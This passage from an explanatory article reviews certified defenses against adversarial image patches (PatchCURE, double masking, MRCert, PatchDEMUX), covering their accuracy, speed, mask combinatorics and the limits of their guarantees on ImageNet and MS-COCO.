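| Defense | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 14 × 2, after last layer | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
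| PatchCURE, 14 × 1, after last layer | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT, fastest | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |

PatchGuard's default backbone was a BagNet, so some of the gain might come from a better network. To check this, Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard on PatchCURE's backbones. With 14 × 2 groups, it had 76.9% clean accuracy but certified only 23.1% of the images. The new backbone therefore accounts for most of the improvement in clean accuracy, and double masking for the improvement in certified robust accuracy. With the same backbone, double masking certified 21 percentage points more than PatchGuard for 14 × 2 groups, 17 more for 14 × 1 and 14 more for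 2 × 2.

On BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, double masking certified 42–44% of the images, compared with 24–28% for PatchGuard. (Two tables in the paper swap the certified figures for these two networks, so it is unclear which is which.)

Smoothed ViT and ECViT also process narrow strips of the image separately, but the fastest PatchCURE version is 84 times as fast as ECViT. Smoothed ViT and ECViT are voting defenses that run the network once for each of many overlapping strips. PatchCURE's seven strips don't overlap, so processing all of them takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass.

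Seven strips would be of little use for voting, because a patch can touch two of them and the leading label would therefore need a margin of more than four votes. Double masking instead requires the combined features of the strips left after masking to give the right label, which can happen even if some of those strips would give the wrong label on their own.

The advantage over voting is less clear on CIFAR-10. ECViT certified 76.4% of images, compared with 67.6% for the fastest 14 × 2 version of PatchCURE. A 2 × 2 version with three layers before the masks certified 80.5%, but it processed only 5.0 images per second, about twice ECViT's speed.

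Masking fewer, larger squares of pixels is also a strong alternative when some slowdown is acceptable. The fastest PatchCleanser setting in the table certified more images than the 14 × 1 version with masks before the first layer, and it ran faster. A pixel defense with four masks takes nearly five times as long as an undefended ViT, and its accuracy is broadly similar to PatchCURE's at that slowdown. The advantage of feature masking is clearest when the defender has time for only one to three passes per image.

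PatchCURE can also use one round of masks for detection. In this mode, the fastest 14 × 2 version certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images per second. This is about ten percentage points lower than the same kind of detector with pixel masks and an ordinary ViT, but almost 80 times as fast.

### The classifier has to be rebuilt

Unlike PatchCleanser, PatchCURE needs access to the classifier's layers and usually requires a different network. Even with no defense, using local attention in all 12 layers reduced the ViT's accuracy from 83.7% to 79.4% for 14 × 2 groups, 77.4% for 14 × 1 and 72.7% for 2 × 2.

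The defender also has to train this network. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViTs with random masks on the feature map at the split, and trained the BagNets from scratch. Changing the split or grouping changes the network, so a defender who wants a different balance between speed and accuracy has to fine-tune and certify it again.

The second part can still be any network that accepts the masked features, and the proof does not limit its receptive field. In principle, a defender could also split an ordinary convolutional network after its first few layers, where receptive fields are still small. Xiang and colleagues say that ScaleCert, a detection defense, uses such a split. But most of the computation would then come after the masks, so a recovery defense would save little time.

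Perhaps for this reason, much of the later work still masks pixels, including that of Jacob and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues also mask pixels and note that small receptive fields constrain the architecture.

*MRCert* is the most direct successor. It offers a stronger guarantee, for inputs that may already contain a patch, by applying up to four masks at once. This is more practical with few masks. PatchCURE's twelve 14 × 1 masks give 793 combinations per image, whereas PatchCleanser's 36 masks would give 66,711. Zhou and colleagues certified the whole ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one GPU.

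The stronger guarantee covers fewer images. Against a 32 × 32 patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE on the same network. For 15.6% of the images, MRCert also guaranteed that every patched version would be certified. Zhou and colleagues built their code on PatchCURE's modified ViT and left faster versions and other backbones to future work.

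## What happens with other patch shapes, several patches, wrong size estimates and other tasks?

Most published results for double masking assume one square patch of known size, but the proof also holds for other shapes and for several patches, provided that at least one mask in the set hides everything the attacker controls and the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the set. A defender who expects other shapes or several patches can keep the algorithm and add masks. Each added mask creates new pairs under which the classifier has to label the image correctly, so certified robust accuracy falls and the number of forward passes rises.

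The covering condition must hold right up to the border of the image. Minority Reports, the earlier detection defense, relies on a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring masks that all hide the patch. Xiang and colleagues point out in notes on their code that no such block exists for a 5 × 5 patch in the corner, because only the mask that starts in the same corner hides it. The original certificate is therefore unsound for patches at the border, and its published certified figures may be too high. Starting the masks two pixels outside the image fixes this.

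### Every rectangle up to 1% of the image

A square that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image is 22 pixels wide. An attacker who may use any rectangle of at most that area can choose from thousands of shapes, including a line one pixel high across the whole image. Xiang and colleagues show that the defender only has to prepare for six rectangles, because every allowed patch fits inside one of them.

One percent of the image is just under 502 pixels, so a patch of height a and width b satisfies a · b < 502. For example, a patch at least 13 pixels high is at most 38 pixels wide, since 502/13 is less than 39. A patch between 13 and 23 pixels high therefore fits inside a 23 × 38 rectangle. The table covers all heights this way. Its last two columns come from the earlier mask formula with six masks per axis.

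| Patch height | Greatest width | Rectangle that contains it | Mask size | Hidden by one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5 × 224 | 41 × 224 | 18% |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12 × 83 | 47 × 106 | 10% |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23 × 38 | 56 × 69 | 8% |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39 × 20 | 69 × 54 | 7% |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84 × 12 | 107 × 47 | 10% |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224 × 5 | 224 × 41 | 18% |

A rectangle as wide as the image can only move up and down, so it needs six masks instead of 36. The six families have 6 + 4 · 36 + 6 = 156 masks in total, which form 12,246 distinct pairs, including each mask paired with itself. The paper does not state how many masks the experiment used, so these counts assume its default.

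The defender also has to check pairs of masks from different families, because exposing a wrong prediction under a mask of one shape may require a mask of another shape. Two full-width strips can hide 37% of the image, about three times as much as two masks for a 22 × 22 square.

On 500 random ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy was 68.2% against a 1% square patch and 49.8% against any 1% rectangle. Allowing any rectangle lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette. The 49.8% on ImageNet is still well above the 32.3% that the best earlier defense certified against a 1% square alone.

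Part of the loss comes from using so few rectangles. Each of the six covers between 1.6% and 2.2% of the image, so the certificate also holds for many patches larger than 1%. A longer list of tighter rectangles would waste less area but need more masks. Xiang and colleagues present their list as a valid example and don't claim it is the best one.

Whether an irregular patch is covered depends on the smallest upright rectangle around it. A 22 × 22 square turned by 45 degrees is about 31 pixels across, so the rectangle around it takes up nearly 2% of the image. A thin diagonal line from corner to corner has very little area, but the rectangle around it is the whole image, so none of the six families covers it.

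### Several patches

One small mask may not hide two patches that are far apart, so the defender can treat each pair of masks as a single combined mask. If the original set covers one patch anywhere, the combined set covers any two patches, because a mask that hides the first can be paired with one that hides the second. Double masking then runs on the combined masks as usual. For K patches, each combined mask consists of K ordinary ones.

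For K patches, the certificate requires correct predictions under every pair of combined masks, which can place up to 2K ordinary masks on the image at once. With two patches, for example, the defender's first two masks may leave a patch visible. To be sure of detecting it, the second round must add the two masks that hide both patches, bringing the total to four.

From a 6 × 6 grid, there are

39 · 38 · 37 · 36 / 24 = 82,251

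ways to choose four masks if their order doesn't matter and a mask may appear more than once. Some of these hide exactly the same pixels. For example, A, A, B, C has the same effect as A, B, B, C. Without such duplicates, 66,711 masked images remain to be classified.

| Masks in the grid | First round, one patch | Certification, one patch | First round, two patches | Certification, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
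| 9 | 9 | 45 | 45 | 255 |
| 16 | 16 | 136 | 136 | 2,516 |
| 36 | 36 | 666 | 666 | 66,711 |

The masked copies that certify an image against one patch thus become the first round against two. Even a clean image on which all predictions agree would need 666 passes, or about 11 seconds at the speed of PatchCleanser's ViT on single images. (The defender could drop the 36 single masks from this round, which saves little.)

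Xiang and colleagues tested two 1% squares on 500 images per dataset. They certified 45.8% of images on ImageNet, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square of roughly the same total area. The figures were 76.6% and 91.2% on CIFAR-10, and 89.2% and 95.6% on ImageNette. The paper doesn't state the mask set for this test either, but they may have used a coarser grid. With 36 masks, certifying 500 images would take up to 33.4 million passes, about as many as certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against one patch.

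If the grid was 6 × 6, four masks for 1% patches could hide 24% of the image, while two masks for a 2% patch hide at most 16%. Four masks can also cover evidence in four separate places, so they may hide an animal's head, feet and tail at once.

No other recovery defense can avoid the factor of two. The earlier argument for one patch and two regions extends to K patches and 2K regions: if two images with different labels differ only inside 2K patch-sized regions, K patches on each are enough to turn both into the same picture. (This extension does not come from the published papers either.)

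### When the size estimate is wrong

The defender has to choose the mask size before seeing an attack. If the defender overestimates the patch size, the guarantee still holds, because a mask that hides a large patch also hides a smaller one inside it, but certified robust accuracy is lower. The standard certification procedure depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for a 64 × 64 patch certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images with the ViT even if the real patch is 32 × 32. Preparing for the right size would have certified 62.1%. Xiang and colleagues found that this fourfold overestimate of the area hardly changed clean accuracy.

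The defender can recover some of this loss with a finer check, which the published papers do not describe for this purpose. The masks for a 64 × 64 patch are 90 pixels wide and start at 0, 27, 54, 81, 108 and 134 along each axis. The masks starting at 0, 54, 108 and 134 are enough to cover every position of a 32 × 32 patch. If the classifier is wrong only for one pair of masks, and both are outside this smaller set, the image fails the usual test. But every 32 × 32 patch still lies inside a mask that gives correct predictions when combined with any second mask, so no such patch can change the label.

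The guarantee no longer holds if the estimated patch size is too small. The next table shows the share of patch positions at which at least one of the default masks for a 32 × 32 patch still hides a larger patch.

| Actual patch | Positions that some mask covers |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% |
| 33 × 33 | 95.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 65.7% |
| 48 × 48 | 33.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 0.1% |

On an image with two-mask correctness, the defense is still provably right at the covered positions, but the attacker can choose one of the others. For example, a 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 extends one column beyond the mask over columns 0 to 63 and starts one column before the next mask. Every masked copy then contains some of the attacker's pixels. One column may be too little for a successful attack, but the proof no longer rules one out.

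For a physical patch, the size estimate depends partly on the assumed distance from the camera. A sticker appears about twice as wide in pixels when the camera is half as far away. A given sticker therefore stays within a limit of 2% of the image only beyond some minimum distance.

Resizing an image can also spread a patch's influence beyond its scaled size. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images sevenfold by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a 4 × 4 block of old ones. A 5-pixel patch becomes 35 pixels wide but can affect a region about 55 pixels wide. If the patch was already in the small image, masks sized for a 35-pixel patch and applied after the enlargement would not fully hide it. The defender can allow for the wider region or mask the image before enlarging it.

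### Changes outside any mask

Double masking guarantees nothing against an attacker who makes small changes all over the image. Every masked copy still contains altered pixels, so no copy is identical to a clean image under the same mask. A mask set that covered these changes would have to include a mask over the whole picture. Double masking also guarantees nothing against a transparent film on the lens, or a sticker whose shadow or glare changes the picture beyond the allowed region.

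Attackers who change only a few pixels can also fall outside the guarantee. Jacob and colleagues describe the patch attack as a special case of attacks that alter a limited number of pixels. A 32 × 32 patch has 1,024 pixels. If the attacker could scatter them freely, the defender would face 1,024 one-pixel patches, far too many for combined masks.

### Images with several labels

Many vision systems have to list everything in a picture instead of choosing one label. These multi-label classifiers score each class and report it as present if the score is above a threshold. *WIP*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, extended double masking to this task by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The full version, *PatchDEMUX* (2025), can build on any certified defense for single-label classifiers, although its experiments use double masking.

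For the class "dog", the defense runs the usual two rounds of masking with two possible labels, "dog" and "no dog". It does the same for every other class and combines the results. If the classifier predicts the correct one of these two labels under every pair of masks on the clean image, no allowed patch can change the defense's output for "dog". The original proof applies to each class separately.

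An image may have certificates for some classes and not for others, so a single certified percentage would hide a lot. Precision is the share of reported classes that are really present, and recall is the share of present classes that the system reports. Their certified versions assume that every answer without a certificate is wrong:

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)

certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

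TP is the number of present classes with a certificate, FN the number of present classes without one, and FP the number of absent classes without one. Jacob and colleagues add up each count over all images in a dataset before dividing.

This assumption is often too pessimistic, because one patch has only one location. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three classes is certified. A patch at the bottom left could hide the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top could hide the people. Counting each class separately gives a certified recall of zero. But no single patch can hide all three, so at least one class is still recognized and the recall is at least 1/3.

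To compute this bound, the procedure marks the vulnerable masks for each uncertified class, as in the earlier check of individual patch locations. It then counts the classes for which each mask is vulnerable. The highest count is the most present classes that one patch can remove. The bound guarantees how many classes survive but not which ones, since that depends on where the attacker puts the patch.

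The same calculation works for false alarms. The worst location for missed objects may differ from the worst location for false alarms, and Jacob and colleagues combine the two in their main results. The combined result is a valid lower bound, although there may be no single patch that reaches it.

### Results on MS-COCO

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. They used a Vision Transformer, 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. They varied the threshold and recorded the precision at several levels of recall. Average precision summarises the resulting curve, here from 25% recall upwards.

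| Setting | Precision at 25% recall | At 50% recall | At 75% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 99.9% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| Clean, defended | 99.9% | 99.2% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| Certified, each class alone | 95.4% | 51.0% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Certified, one patch location | 95.7% | 56.0% | 26.4% | 44.9% |

With a strict threshold that gives 25% certified recall, almost everything the defense reports is correct even under attack. At 75% certified recall, certified precision falls to 26.4%. On PASCAL VOC, an easier dataset with 20 classes, average precision was 92.6% on clean images and 56.0% with the location-aware certificate.

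Jacob and colleagues attribute the large gap on MS-COCO partly to its many small objects. The workshop version shows how much small objects matter even without an attack. At the standard threshold, the defense raised precision on clean images from 88.1% to 92.7% but lowered recall from 79.2% to 61.8%.

The decision rule probably explains both changes. If one mask hides a toaster completely, the classifier outputs "no toaster", and adding a second mask can't reveal it. Double masking therefore returns "no toaster" even if the other 35 masks give "toaster". Each mask in this experiment was a square 128 pixels wide on a 448 × 448 image, so the defense tends to miss objects that fit inside one mask, unless the classifier can infer them from their surroundings. Mistaken detections of small objects disappear in the same way.

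Results for individual classes fit this explanation. For "person", the area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.95 on clean images with the defense and 0.86 with certification. For "toaster", it was 0.16 and 0.01. The undefended classifier was already poor at finding toasters, with an area of 0.33.

One forward pass gives the scores for all 80 classes, so the defense does not have to run the network separately for each. It still takes longer than single-label double masking, because a disagreement about any one class starts a second round. The median time per image was 31 ms without a defense, 1.5 seconds when the defense handled only one class and 5.7 seconds when it handled all 80. Using 16 masks instead of 36 cut the 80-class time to 1.9 seconds and lowered average precision by at most about two points.

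If the underlying defense can handle several patches, the class-by-class certificate can too. The tighter bound assumes a single patch, and to cover several it would have to consider combinations of locations.

### Detection, segmentation and printed patches

Double masking extends easily to multi-label classification because the task is a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. An object detector, by contrast, returns boxes whose number and position can change from one masked copy to the next. A segmentation network labels every pixel, including those under the patch, where the original content may be impossible to recover. Jacob and colleagues note that certified robustness is harder to define for detection and segmentation.

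Masks are also useful for object detection and segmentation, but the predictions are combined differently. ObjectSeeker, a 2022 defense for object detection, uses masking against patches that hide objects from the detector. The certified segmentation defense from the same year masks parts of the image, reconstructs them from what is still visible and then runs the segmentation network on the completed images. Neither defense guarantees that the complete output stays correct, as double masking does.

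There is little evidence from printed patches. Xiang and colleagues inserted all their test patches digitally, as did Saxena and colleagues with traffic signs. Jacob and colleagues ran no attacks on PatchDEMUX, because the certificate gives a lower bound for every patch in the threat model. A physical test could measure how often a real sticker stays within the assumed size and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, though it could not refute the proof.
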